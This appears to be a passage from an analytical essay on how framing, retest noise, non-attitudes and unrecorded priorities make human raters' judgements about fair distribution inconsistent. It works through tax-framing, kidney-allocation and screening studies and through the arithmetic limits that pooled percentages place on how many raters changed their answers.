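The law could instead treat a couple with children as the normal case and add a surcharge for childless couples. Schelling asked whether poor childless couples should pay as large a surcharge as rich ones, and the students objected to that too. But the reduction and the surcharge are the same number, the difference in the last column. The objection to the reduction requires the poor couple's difference to be at least as large as the rich couple's, and the objection to the surcharge requires it to be smaller, so no tax schedule can satisfy someone who holds both views.

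Schelling's demonstration doesn't show how many people hold both views. McCaffery and Baron tested this with a within-subject design. 49 people completed an online questionnaire of 32 screens in random order. Each screen described the taxes of a couple earning $25,000 and a couple earning $100,000. Half the screens described the difference in tax as a bonus and half as a surcharge, but the final tax bills were the same under both descriptions. Some items concerned children and others marriage. Participants said whether the bonus or surcharge was too large for the high earners or for the low earners, on a six-point scale with no neutral answer. They also rated its overall fairness.

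On average, people judged the bonuses too large for high earners and the surcharges too large for low earners, so the mean ratings reversed. They also rated bonuses as fairer overall than the equivalent surcharges. The individual results show how many people contributed to the reversal on the first question. The last column counts the rest of the 49 participants.

| Items | Predicted reversal | Opposite reversal | Neither |
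|---|---|---|---|
| Children, one earner | 19 | 1 | 29 |
| Children, two earners | 13 | 1 | 35 |
| Marriage, one earner | 10 | 3 | 36 |
| Marriage, two earners | 13 | 5 | 31 |

People who wavered at random would reverse in each direction about equally often. If the 20 people who reversed on the one-earner child items had each been equally likely to reverse in either direction, the chance of at least 19 reversing in the predicted direction would be about 1 in 50,000. Some individuals therefore favour opposite distributions when the wording changes. The results for marriage are weaker, and each is only just significant at the usual 5% level.

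But 29 of the 49 raters did not reverse even on the items with the most reversals. Their average ratings either stayed on the same side of the scale or fell exactly in the middle under at least one wording. Some may have applied one principle throughout. Others may have moved without crossing the midpoint, for example by judging the bonus for the rich much too large and the surcharge for the rich only slightly too large. The mean ratings can't separate these groups. Concluding from the means that people in general reverse would be the sweeping generalisation that Regenwetter and Robinson warn against.

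A minority of switchers can nevertheless reverse a pool's majority judgement. Suppose that none of the other 29 raters was exactly in the middle, and that each took the same side under both wordings. The majority would say that the bonus is too large for the rich and that the surcharge is too large for the poor as long as between 6 and 23 of those 29 took the "too large for the rich" side.

The participants did take the amounts into account. When high earners received $6,000 and low earners $1,000, the ratings leaned towards "too much for high income", and when the amounts were $3,000 and $2,000, they leaned the other way by about the same distance. But the participants were paid volunteers who found the questionnaire on the Web, so the proportion who showed the reversal, 19 of 49, can't be used to estimate how common it is among taxpayers.

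McCaffery and Baron found that the layout of a table could also affect judgements. In a second experiment with 100 people, one proposed system taxed each spouse separately. At a household income of $50,000, one-earner couples paid $12,600 and two-earner couples paid $5,600, whether or not they were married. People liked the system more when the table put married and unmarried couples side by side, which showed that marriage made no difference, than when it put one-earner and two-earner couples side by side, which showed the $7,000 gap. In another comparison, people favoured a steeper rise in tax with income when they saw percentages than when they saw dollars. A flat percentage already takes more dollars from the rich, so it can look progressive in dollars.

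Not everyone has found Schelling's effect. In 1999, Traub used a questionnaire to test it on 219 employees of German firms. According to McCaffery and Baron, Traub's participants also preferred bonuses to surcharges and tended to favour rules that suited themselves, but Traub rejected the Schelling hypothesis. The design was between-subject, so differences between people could have hidden a modest effect, especially if self-interest influenced the answers. McCaffery and Baron showed participants both wordings, which avoids that problem but could have encouraged them to treat the wordings as calling for different answers. It could also have reduced the effect by helping them notice that the wordings were equivalent.

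The largest of these studies supports Schelling. *All's fair in taxation* (Kuehnhanss and Heyndels, 2018) reports a survey experiment with 608 local politicians in Flanders. The politicians granted larger premiums for having children to low-income families when the question described a benefit, and to high-income families when it described a tax. The same kind of effect appeared in another scenario based on the politicians' real powers. Because these politicians might write such rules themselves, unfamiliarity with public policy is a less convincing explanation than it would be for online volunteers.

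The effect also varied with the ideology of the politicians' parties, so a pool's response to a change of wording may depend on who is in it. This overlaps with the aggregation view, since raters can differ both in their principles and in how easily wording affects their judgements. The main result describes the politicians as a group and does not give the share of individuals who would have reversed. McCaffery and Baron's 19 to 1 result is more direct evidence about individuals, although it comes from a much smaller sample.

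### The same question asked again

People also change their answers to the same question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of those pairs appeared in every session. The researchers varied the order of the details and which patient appeared on the left to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in a second.

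In the larger study, three of the six repeated pairs were easy and three were hard. People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% of the time on the hard ones. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents, had waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and was obese. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

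These percentages understate the retest rate, which is how often a person changes their answer when asked the identical question again. Someone who chooses A eight times out of ten is 80% stable on this measure, and so 20% unstable. But if we pick two of those ten answers at random, there is a 36% chance that they differ.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time on any repeated pair. On the hard pair described above, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answers. The number of details that differed between the patients did not explain much either. One of the easy pairs differed in all five, and people still gave their usual answer 99% of the time.

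Close calls better explained why people changed their answers. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers to estimate how much priority that person gave each patient. On the hard pairs, people changed their answers more when the two priorities were close. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who changes their answer in such a case may be indifferent between the patients and may have a stable way of deciding that makes either answer acceptable.

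Wavering of this kind can reverse a narrow majority. On the hard pair above, 52.9% of all answers favoured patient A. If the 52 participants each answered once more, and each wavered independently, a rough calculation gives about a one in four chance that most answers would favour B. Independent wavering could not plausibly explain the neighbours' dispute, because it would leave the expected split unchanged, and the share favouring the unequal settlement fell from 75% to at most 29%. A shift that large requires something that pushes many people in the same direction, as a change in presentation can.

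Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each person's answers from each session, then checked how often two models chose the same patient across all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with about 73% for models of different people. A person's answers from an earlier session therefore seem to predict their later choices only slightly better than another person's answers do.

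That comparison understates how consistent people are. Sixty answers are too few to pin down how a person decides. Even when the researchers simulated a rater who followed fixed rules without error, models from different sessions agreed on only about 89% of pairs. The models of different people used answers from all sessions, so they had far more data. With equal data, the gap between agreeing with oneself and agreeing with a stranger would probably be larger.

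### Noise and real changes of mind

A later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), again used pairs of kidney patients, now with eight details for each patient. It analysed 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five planned sessions. Each session included six repeated pairs, each shown twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Changes were more common on difficult pairs, as in the earlier study, and among people who took more of the patients' details into account.

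The researchers separated noise from a real change of mind because the two call for different treatment. If a rater answers differently because they are tired or distracted, a developer should not let that answer alter the training target. If the rater has thought further and now holds another view, averaging the old answers with the new ones gives a target that the rater no longer accepts. Giving more weight to recent answers would suit a rater who has learned something, but it would make matters worse for one who has grown tired. (Which of two conflicting answers deserves authority is a further question, even when the cause is known.)

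To look for different kinds of change, Keswani and colleagues estimated how much each detail counted for each person in each session. They then divided people by whether their answers to the repeated pairs were stable and whether these estimated weights were stable:

| Repeated answers | Estimated weights | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on the details they considered most important |
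| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also narrowed their focus, from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many details, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many details but changed how much each one counted |

The table suggests that a single noise setting would describe this population badly. It does not show that about half of all people are unstable in an absolute sense, because the dividing lines were the medians.

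Some of the change seems to reflect a drift in how people decide, rather than random noise around a fixed view. If a person only wavered around a fixed view, a model trained on an early session should make about as many errors a day later as a week later. But for the 153 people who were unstable in both respects, errors increased as more questions separated the prediction from the training data. The increase was significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested and fell just short of significance for the fourth.

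Drift can still have more than one cause. People who came to rely on fewer details may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been saving effort after hundreds of similar questions. Both explanations predict the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why a particular person changed, even with data from many sessions, and also need to ask for reasons.

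Interviews provide some evidence that individuals change their minds. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they would allocate kidneys. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. People also construct judgements during interviews, so the interviewer's questions may have prompted some of these changes. But the participants gave reasons, which a record of choices does not contain.

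The interviews also suggest another source of apparent instability, because half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that give additional units of a detail unequal weight. A person might, for example, ignore alcohol use below a certain level and weigh it heavily above that level. A model that gives each detail one fixed weight will misdescribe this person, and its estimates may change between sessions because the patients differ. Some of the unstable weights in the larger study could therefore belong to people who followed a stable rule.

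### Raters who may have no view

A rater may also have no view on the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether answers reflect preferences before debating how to combine them. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call answers without an opinion behind them non-attitudes, and a developer can learn nothing about a rater's values from them. A constructed preference, by contrast, does reflect something the person cares about, even if another concern would have come to mind on another day. If someone chooses A in three-quarters of the contexts in which they face the question, it is reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A.

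Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in existing datasets of human feedback, which contained ratings of chatbot answers and of how harmful various requests were, not judgements about distribution. One person rated the same exchange of greetings between a user and a chatbot three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. It is hard to see what view of the exchange could explain all three ratings. Another person gave one version of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm score of 100 and another version a score of 0.

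Such extremes were not typical. The researchers identified three pairs of harmful requests that they judged to have the same meaning in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other about 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart about 17% of the time. A rater might, however, have noticed a difference that the researchers considered irrelevant.

The more consistent half of the raters also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. Inconsistency here went with more permissive ratings on average, so it may not cancel out in a large pool as symmetrical noise would tend to.

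Removing any group of raters will change some close majorities, so the relevant comparison for that figure is with removing the same number of raters at random. The scale may also have created part of the link between consistency and severity. A person who gives nearly every request a score of 100 will look very consistent and have a high average, whether or not they read closely. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

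Similar filtering could distort a pool of distributive judgements. In the kidney study, people who took more details into account gave less stable answers. A rater who looks only at the total number of households fed will pass almost any consistency test. A rater who weighs that total against the needs of the far neighbourhood faces more close calls and is more likely to fail. A developer who keeps only the most consistent raters may therefore be left with those who care about only one thing.

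## The view that the questions miss what raters value

A rater can also fail a consistency test because the questions leave out something they care about. Suppose a rater wants the near and far neighbourhoods to receive equal numbers of deliveries. When asked who should get today's food, the rater remembers that Near got the last delivery and picks Far. A week later, Far has had the last delivery, so the rater picks Near. The dataset records only the two neighbourhoods and the answer, so the rater appears to prefer Far to Near and also Near to Far.

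With three neighbourhoods, the record can even contain a cycle. The rater might choose Near over Middle after a delivery to Middle, Middle over Far after a delivery to Far, and Far over Near after a delivery to Near.

The rater in this example applied one principle throughout, so their judgement doesn't need correcting. A different aggregation rule would not help, because the answers don't include the delivery history that explains them.

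### Priorities about a whole policy

Flanigan and Si built a formal model of raters like this one. In the model, a decision rule is a policy that gives an output for every possible case. A person has several priorities, weighted by importance, and each priority ranks whole rules. One priority could be to feed as many people as possible, and another could be to serve two groups in proportion to their size.

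A pairwise question asks about a single case, so the person has to work out what each priority implies there. In the model, they take some rule as a background, change its output in that one case to each of the two options in turn, and compare the results:

gap = u(background with option y in this case) − u(background with option y′ in this case)

Here u is the value that the priority gives to a whole rule, and a positive gap favours y. For example, a charity has two deliveries to make and must decide which neighbourhood gets the first. The priority gives a value of 1 to any rule that sends one delivery to each neighbourhood and 0 to any rule that sends both to the same one.

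| Second delivery goes to | Value if first goes to Near | Value if first goes to Far | Gap (Near minus Far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Far | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The right answer for this rater depends entirely on the other delivery. Flanigan and Si call such a priority inseparable. If the rater only wanted to feed the most people, and a delivery to Near always fed 30 more people, the gap would be the same wherever the other delivery went, and the priority would be perfectly separable. Their examples of inseparable priorities are proportionality, egalitarianism (nobody should receive too little in the long run) and equal treatment of people who differ only in a protected characteristic. All three require comparing what a rule does in different cases.

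The person isn't told where the second delivery will go, so in the model they combine the gaps from all possible backgrounds into one number for each priority, for example by averaging. They then add up the weighted support for y and for y′ separately. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and only the difference between the two sums affects the answer.

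### What pairwise answers cannot reveal

In the table, the two gaps average to zero, so this rater's concern for equal service has no effect on their answers. The same happens with any priority that Flanigan and Si call perfectly inseparable, meaning that half of the possible backgrounds favour one option by a fixed amount and the other half favour its rival by the same amount. Swapping the options leaves the collection of gaps unchanged, so anyone who treats all backgrounds alike must find equal support for both.

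Pairwise comparisons about single cases therefore cannot identify how much weight a person gives such a priority. The weight could be zero or anything short of the person's entire concern, and only the amount of noise in the answers would differ. Unlimited data would not help, nor would knowing in advance that the person might hold the priority.

The resulting policy can be very bad for the rater. Suppose a rater gives 90% of the weight to equal service and 10% to a preference for Near, where the rater's family lives. The concern for equal service cancels out, so the answers reflect only the preference for Near. A developer who fits a policy to those answers will send both deliveries to Near. By the rater's own weights, that policy is worth 0.10, while one delivery to each neighbourhood is worth 0.95.

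Other inseparable priorities do affect the answers, but a developer can misread those answers. Suppose a rater wants Near to get 60% of deliveries and Far to get 40%, and scores a policy by adding up the squared differences between each neighbourhood's share and its target, then making the total negative. One delivery each scores −0.02, both to Near scores −0.32 and both to Far scores −0.72. If the second delivery goes to Far, sending the first to Near rather than Far improves the score by 0.70. If the second goes to Near, sending the first to Far rather than Near improves it by only 0.30. Averaged over the two cases, Near is the better choice for the first delivery, and the same is true of the second. The developer's model fits these answers perfectly and sends everything to Near, although the rater wanted a 60–40 split.

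Those answers look consistent. But when a person combines separable and inseparable priorities, their answers may not fit any single set of scores and may form cycles. Flanigan and Si offer this as one explanation for the inconsistency that developers find in pairwise data.

The cancellation depends on a rater treating every possible background alike, and real raters probably don't. A rater who believes that volunteers favour short drives may assume that Near already gets most of the food, and so choose Far. Another rater with the same priority may believe that Far is well supplied and choose Near. Their answers carry some information about the priority, but when pooled, the two raters seem to disagree about fairness when they actually disagree about the facts. Telling both of them how many deliveries each neighbourhood has had would remove that disagreement.

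These results are mathematical. Flanigan and Si cite research showing that people care about fair distribution and fair procedures, but they did not test whether inseparable priorities cause actual raters' judgements to reverse.

### Letting raters say they cannot decide

Forced choices also fail to record how torn the rater felt. Suppose a rater has two equally weighted priorities. On one question, the first priority favours y by 0.8 and the second favours y′ by 0.7, so the weighted support is 0.40 for y and 0.35 for y′. On another question, the first priority favours y by 0.1 and the second is neutral, so the support is 0.05 for y and 0 for y′. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so Bradley-Terry predicts the same split of answers. Flanigan and Si treat the first case as conflict, because there are strong reasons on both sides, and the second as indifference, because there is little reason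 to choose either. If the rater must pick one anyway, the answer may be arbitrary and may change the next time the question comes up.

People do seem to experience indecision when making these choices. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of 20 kidney-allocation interviews by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues for signs of indecision, such as hedging, self-correction and statements that the choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and signs on two or more of the three comparisons in eight. One participant said of a choice between two patients, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

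Flanigan and Si then simulated raters who weigh five features of a recipient, to test how forced answers affect a learned model. The simulated raters answered normally when they had a clear view. When they did not, some flipped a coin, some followed their single most important priority, and some chose the recipient most like themselves. The model did not account for this and estimated the weights badly. For example, when raters fell back on their top priority, the model overestimated how much they cared about it in 38 of 40 runs.

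The effect on decisions was usually small, with the learned rules losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake on average. In the worst possible case, they lost between 17% and 39%. A developer who checks only average performance could easily miss these worst-case losses. Raters who favoured people like themselves produced the largest losses on both measures.

In a second set of simulations, raters could report that they were undecided. With moderate indecision, the total error in the estimated weights after 100 questions was 0.014, out of a maximum of 2. The error was 0.16 when raters had to choose, even though they resolved their indecision exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, and 0.34 when the learner discarded the undecided cases. An "undecided" answer is informative because it means the competing considerations nearly balance or none of them matters much. Asking raters which of these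 applied made almost no difference.

This is a good argument against discarding undecided answers, but the size of the gain may not carry over to real people. The simulated raters reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, while real raters might click "undecided" to avoid thinking. The learner also chose each question to be as informative as possible, and undecided answers may help less when questions are random. When indecision was most widespread, the forced-choice raters did better on some measures, although that comparison relies on the generous assumption that people can resolve constant indecision without bias.

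### A screening test for everyone or a better one for half

A series of studies on medical screening produced answers that look odd until we consider what the respondents may have valued. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked people to choose between two tests for colon cancer under a fixed budget. The cheaper test could reach the whole population and save 1,000 lives, while the more effective test could reach half the population and save 1,100. Of the prospective jurors, 56% chose the cheaper test, as did 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision making.

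In 2000, members of the same group randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the question, and in some versions neither test could reach everyone. Far fewer people preferred the less effective test when it no longer covered the whole population, according to *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect* (Ubel, Baron and Asch, 2001). That paper reports a follow-up that gave each participant several scenarios. In the first of its two studies, the preference for equity was again stronger when the wider programme covered everyone than when it covered half the population.

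The pattern is coherent for a rater who holds that nobody should miss out on a benefit that could reach everyone. In the original question, only the cheaper test can reach everyone, and the rater may think that is worth giving up 100 lives. Once both tests leave people out, neither satisfies the principle, and the rater can choose the test that saves more lives. If a lottery decides who gets tested, the better test also gives each person a higher chance of survival. It would be puzzling for concern about coverage to fade so quickly if people simply thought that wider coverage was worth some lives.

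The reasons participants gave in 1996 fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Most who chose the cheaper test appealed to equity. A smaller number said that offering a test to only half the population was not politically feasible, or that 100 extra lives were too few to justify leaving people out. Concern about political feasibility would lead to much the same drop, since it no longer favours the cheaper test once neither programme covers everyone.

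Ubel, Baron and Asch describe the shift as a framing effect. But a test that reaches everyone differs from a test that reaches half, so the shift is not a frame reversal. The dispute is over whether that difference matters in itself or only makes equity easier to notice. The shift in the group's preference also does not establish how many individuals hold the all-or-nothing principle.

### Whether redescription can excuse anything

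It is suspiciously easy to defend a pattern of answers in this way. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain how to do it for any pattern. Suppose a rater chooses A over B on one form and B over A on another. We can redescribe the options as "A on form 1", "B on form 1", "A on form 2" and "B on form 2". No option then appears in more than one question, so the answers can't contradict each other, and some preference order will fit them. This works equally well for a thoughtful rater and for one who clicks at random. If such redescription is always allowed, requirements such as transitivity no longer rule out any pattern of answers.

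Dietrich and List reply that every theory of choice depends on some decision about what counts as the same option, including the standard theory, under which the rater is inconsistent. We can constrain that decision by asking which properties could plausibly matter to the person and whether they predict choices in new situations. For example, "the rater favours whichever neighbourhood has had fewer deliveries" predicts an answer for every delivery history, while "the rater prefers A on form 1" predicts nothing about form 3. An explanation that matches past answers by coincidence is likely to fail on new ones.

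They also use guests picking fruit from a basket to distinguish two ways context can affect a choice. Polite Pauline is a version of the guest who declines the last piece of fruit. She always cares about the same properties, but whether an apple is the last one depends on the basket. Weak-willed William behaves like Pauline until the basket contains a chocolate-covered pear, whose smell makes him forget his manners and grab the biggest fruit. The equal-service rater resembles Pauline. A rater who shows the Schelling effect is more like William, because a change of wording seems to change which principle they consider.

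But prediction alone can't distinguish these cases, because William is predictable too. Exley and Kessler (2020) found a similarly predictable pattern in *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*. Participants decided how to take money from two other people who each held small tokens worth 1 cent and large tokens worth 2 cents. In one scenario, the first person had 140 small and 70 large tokens and the second had 100 small and 90 large, so each had $2.80. The participant had to take 80 cents in total, and taking 40 cents from each would have kept their totals equal.

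Some participants instead equalised whichever kind of token they were handling. With small tokens, they took 60 cents from the first person and 20 from the second, leaving both with 80 small tokens. With large tokens, they took 20 cents from the first and 60 from the second, leaving both with 60 large tokens. The first person therefore ended up 40 cents poorer than the second when participants handled small tokens, and 40 cents richer when they handled large ones.

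Depending on the starting amounts, participants gave up equality in total money for this narrower equality in 28% to 48% of decisions. The same people reversed their choices when only the type of token changed, and the pattern persisted with higher stakes and when participants were screened for comprehension. If we redescribed the options so that these participants valued "equality in the tokens on the screen", we could predict their answers in new scenarios quite well. But all the tokens became cash, and as Exley and Kessler point out, participants had no reason to care more about cash from one type than from the other. They suggest that people may have been simplifying the problem by applying fairness to the part they could control.

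A useful test therefore has to vary the supposed value and the presentation separately. Researchers would write down the equal-service principle first, then ask the rater about new delivery histories. If the rater holds the principle, their choice between Near and Far should change when the history changes and stay the same when only the wording does. The principle should also predict answers to a different kind of question, such as a choice between complete schedules, where the rater should prefer alternating deliveries to sending them all to one place. If the principle predicts new answers no better than a single score for each neighbourhood with random error, there is little reason to think the original questions missed something the rater values.

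In the screening studies, if raters follow the all-or-nothing principle, support for the cheaper test should fall sharply even when its coverage drops only from 100% to 99%, whereas it should hardly change if their concern for coverage is gradual. Researchers could also keep the facts the same and change the population used to describe them. A test that reaches everyone in one state and no one in another state of equal size reaches half the people in the two states combined. Someone who supports the test under the first description but rejects it under the second would need a reason why the state border matters.

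## What pooled figures can and cannot prove

If every rater is consistent, as the aggregation view holds, the group's percentages must stay within certain limits. If they fall outside those limits, some raters must have changed their answers or given circular ones, and we can know this without a record of who gave which answer. But percentages within the limits could come from consistent raters or, nearly always, from raters who change their answers a great deal.

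### Two presentations of one choice

Suppose a developer presents plans A and B on two different forms, and everyone has to pick one. Each rater falls into one of four groups, depending on what they would pick on each form:

| Choice on form 1 | Choice on form 2 | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | a |
| B | B | b |
| A | B | c |
| B | A | d |

The share who choose A is p = a + c on form 1 and q = a + d on form 2. Subtracting gives p − q = c − d, since a, the share who always choose A, cancels out. The share who would change their answer is c + d, which is at least as large as the difference between c and d.

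For the upper limit, we add the shares instead. This gives p + q = 2a + c + d, so c + d can't exceed p + q. Counting the choices of B in the same way gives 2 − p − q = 2b + c + d, so c + d can't exceed 2 − p − q either. Therefore:

|p − q| ≤ share who would change ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

In the neighbours' dispute, the shares were 75% and at most 29%, so this formula gives a minimum of 46%. If nobody rated the two settlements equally, the maximum is 96%.

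This reasoning works only if the same people did both tasks or researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. The 46% follows arithmetically from the answers if the same people did both, but under random assignment it is an estimate of how many would have answered differently in the other task. If each task had 50 participants, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points, so the true minimum could be as low as 29%.

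Goldin and Reck (2018) explain in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that the difference between two percentages equals the share of people who change only if they all change in the same direction. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data if they have to opt in, and 65% do if they have to opt out. If no customers do the opposite of the default, 25% follow the default, 40% always allow the use and 35% always refuse. If some do the opposite, the share who change could be anything from 25% to 95%.

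People's judgements about fair distribution can reverse in opposite directions. On McCaffery and Baron's tax items about marriage and two-earner couples, 13 people reversed in the predicted direction and 5 in the opposite direction. Those 18 people would shift a pooled count by only 8, because opposite reversals cancel out.

Even when the percentages on two forms are identical, many raters may be changing their answers. If 40% choose A on each form, up to 80% of raters could be switching, half in each direction. In cases like this, Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same option both times prefer it, and they leave open what everyone else prefers. Under these assumptions, the 80% who switch could all prefer A, even though 60% of raters choose B on each form.

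### Whether random error could move the majority

Perhaps the raters were just careless. Suppose a share t of them really prefers A, and every answer has the same chance e of being wrong. The expected share choosing A is then:

t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(t − 1/2)

As long as e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, and the expected share stays on the same side of one half as t. For example, if 70% prefer A and 20% of answers are wrong, the expected share choosing A is 62%. Error moves the expected share towards one half but not past it. This is true even if one form is more confusing than the other, provided that each form confuses everyone equally. When the true split is close, a small sample can still show the wrong majority by chance.

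Error of this kind would make a real shift look smaller. If 10% of answers in both of the neighbours' tasks were mistakes, the observed difference of 46 points would correspond to a difference of about 58 points in people's actual preferences.

Unequal error is harder to dismiss. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, but a badly designed form makes 30% of those raters tick B by mistake, while only 5% of B's supporters tick A. A gets 44% of the answers and loses its majority, although nobody's view has changed. This could happen if the form made it hard to find the total number of households fed, which A's supporters want to know. The lower limit is still correct, but it applies to changed answers, some of which may be mistakes.

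### Comparisons that prove less than they seem to

The limits do not apply if the two forms went to different kinds of people. If donors filled in one form and recipients the other, the figure could fall from 75% to 29% without anyone changing their answer. The same problem arises when a developer changes the wording halfway through a project and the pool of raters also changes.

The limits also don't apply to averages. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people said what salary they would pay one or both of two computer programmers. One had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, with an average of $33,200 compared with $31,200. Among people who saw only one candidate, the average offer was $26,800 for the experienced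 programmer and $32,700 for the one with better grades.

If the groups were comparable, some people must have been willing to offer different salaries in the two settings, but anyone who did may not have changed their mind about which candidate was worth more. Suppose half the people always value the experienced programmer more and the other half always value the one with better grades more. Judging the two side by side, the first half would pay $10,000 more for their favourite and the second half $6,000 more for theirs, so the experienced programmer is $2,000 ahead on average. Judging one at a time, the first half would pay only $1,000 more and the second half $12,800 more, so the programmer with better grades is $5,900 ahead. These averages match the gaps in the experiment without any individual reversing their order. Comparing an average rating with a majority vote is even riskier, because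 the two can disagree even when every rater votes for the option they scored higher.

We can adapt the method to forms with different numbers of options. On one of the charity's forms, 34 of 100 people picked plan A from three plans, and on the other, 34 of 100 preferred A to B. A consistent rater who picks A from all three must also prefer it to B, so if everyone is consistent, A's count on the three-plan form can't be higher than its count against B. The counts are equal, so they give no evidence that anyone was inconsistent. If 40 people had picked A from the three plans, at least 6 must have been inconsistent.

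### Counting around a cycle

For a cycle, we can count how many of three statements each rater accepts: A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. A rater with a consistent ranking accepts one or two. A rater whose answers form this cycle accepts all three, and one whose answers form the reverse cycle accepts none.

Let S be the sum of the three shares of raters who accept each statement, which is also the average number of statements that a rater accepts. If a share k of raters accepts all three and everyone else accepts at most two, then:

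S ≤ 3k + 2(1 − k) = 2 + k, so k ≥ S − 2

If 75% of raters accept each statement, S is 2.25, and at least 25% of raters must have given cyclic answers. The figure can be exactly 25% if the other 75% are divided equally among the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Similarly, if S is below 1, at least 1 − S of the raters must have given answers that form the reverse cycle.

Consistent raters therefore always produce an S between 1 and 2. Psychologists call these limits the triangle inequalities, and usually write the upper one as follows:

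P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This is the same as S ≤ 2, because everyone who doesn't choose A over C chooses C over A.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of preferences*, illustrate the upper limit with two academics who choose between pairs of meeting places offered by their students. The first picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. She teaches in three different buildings and always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching that day, so her choices are rational even though the totals look irrational. Her S is exactly 2. The second picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, which gives an S of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. No mixture of rankings can produce those figures, because A would have to beat C at least 80% of the time.

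The same arithmetic applies if each set of answers comes from a different rater rather than a different occasion. The first academic's majority cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent, as in Condorcet's paradox. The second academic's majorities form the order A, B, C, but at least 10% of the sets of answers must be cyclic. A developer who checks only for majority cycles would flag the first dataset and miss the inconsistency in the second.

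### Two populations with the same percentages

Inside the limits, the percentages can't tell us whether anyone is inconsistent. Here are two very different populations:

| Raters' answers | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 1/3 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 2/3 |
| Reverse cycle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 1/3 |
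| **Share choosing A over B** | **2/3** | **2/3** |
| **Share choosing B over C** | **2/3** | **2/3** |
| **Share choosing C over A** | **2/3** | **2/3** |

The first population could consist of people who maximise the total, favour the worst-off or minimise the gap. In the second, every rater is inconsistent. A developer who has only the last three rows can't tell the two populations apart, however many people answer.

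*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) uses nearly the same pair of cases to criticise the triangle inequalities as a test. Another of Birnbaum's invented datasets contains 200 complete sets of answers. The shares are 79.5% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 59.5% for C over A, so S is 1.99, just inside the limit, and someone who saw only these percentages would find nothing wrong. But 71 of the 200 sets form the cycle, making it the most common pattern, and another 11 form its reverse. Birnbaum fits these data very closely by assuming that about two-thirds of the true preferences are cyclic, the rest follow the ranking A, C, B, and around a fifth of answers are mistakes.

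Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober tested 107 datasets that pooled different people's real choices. Only 12 fell outside the limits, 4 of them by a statistically significant amount, which is no more than chance would produce. They concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences, but acknowledged that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. Their main defence is that their explanation is simpler.

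That defence is reasonable if the question is whether we need cyclic preferences to explain the data. It is much weaker if a developer wants to know how many raters have them, because Birnbaum's second population would also pass the test. Passing is also easier, and so less impressive, when there are fewer options. Si calculates that two-thirds of all possible combinations of shares satisfy the limits with three options, 25% with four and 4.8% with five.

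### When consistent raters are also unreliable

The limits so far assume that each rater has one fixed answer to each question. Si's framework, collective rationalisability, also covers raters who choose with some randomness. A group's shares are collectively rationalisable under a theory of choice if they equal a weighted average of the choices of individuals who all follow that theory. The framework doesn't require knowing how many types of people there are or what each type prefers.

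The limits then depend on how the randomness works. One common theory is that people choose more reliably the more strongly they prefer one option to the other. For three options, this again limits S to between 1 and 2. If some pairs can also be hard to compare for other reasons, the range widens to between 0.5 and 2.5. Three shares of 75% give an S of 2.25, which is outside the first range but inside the second.

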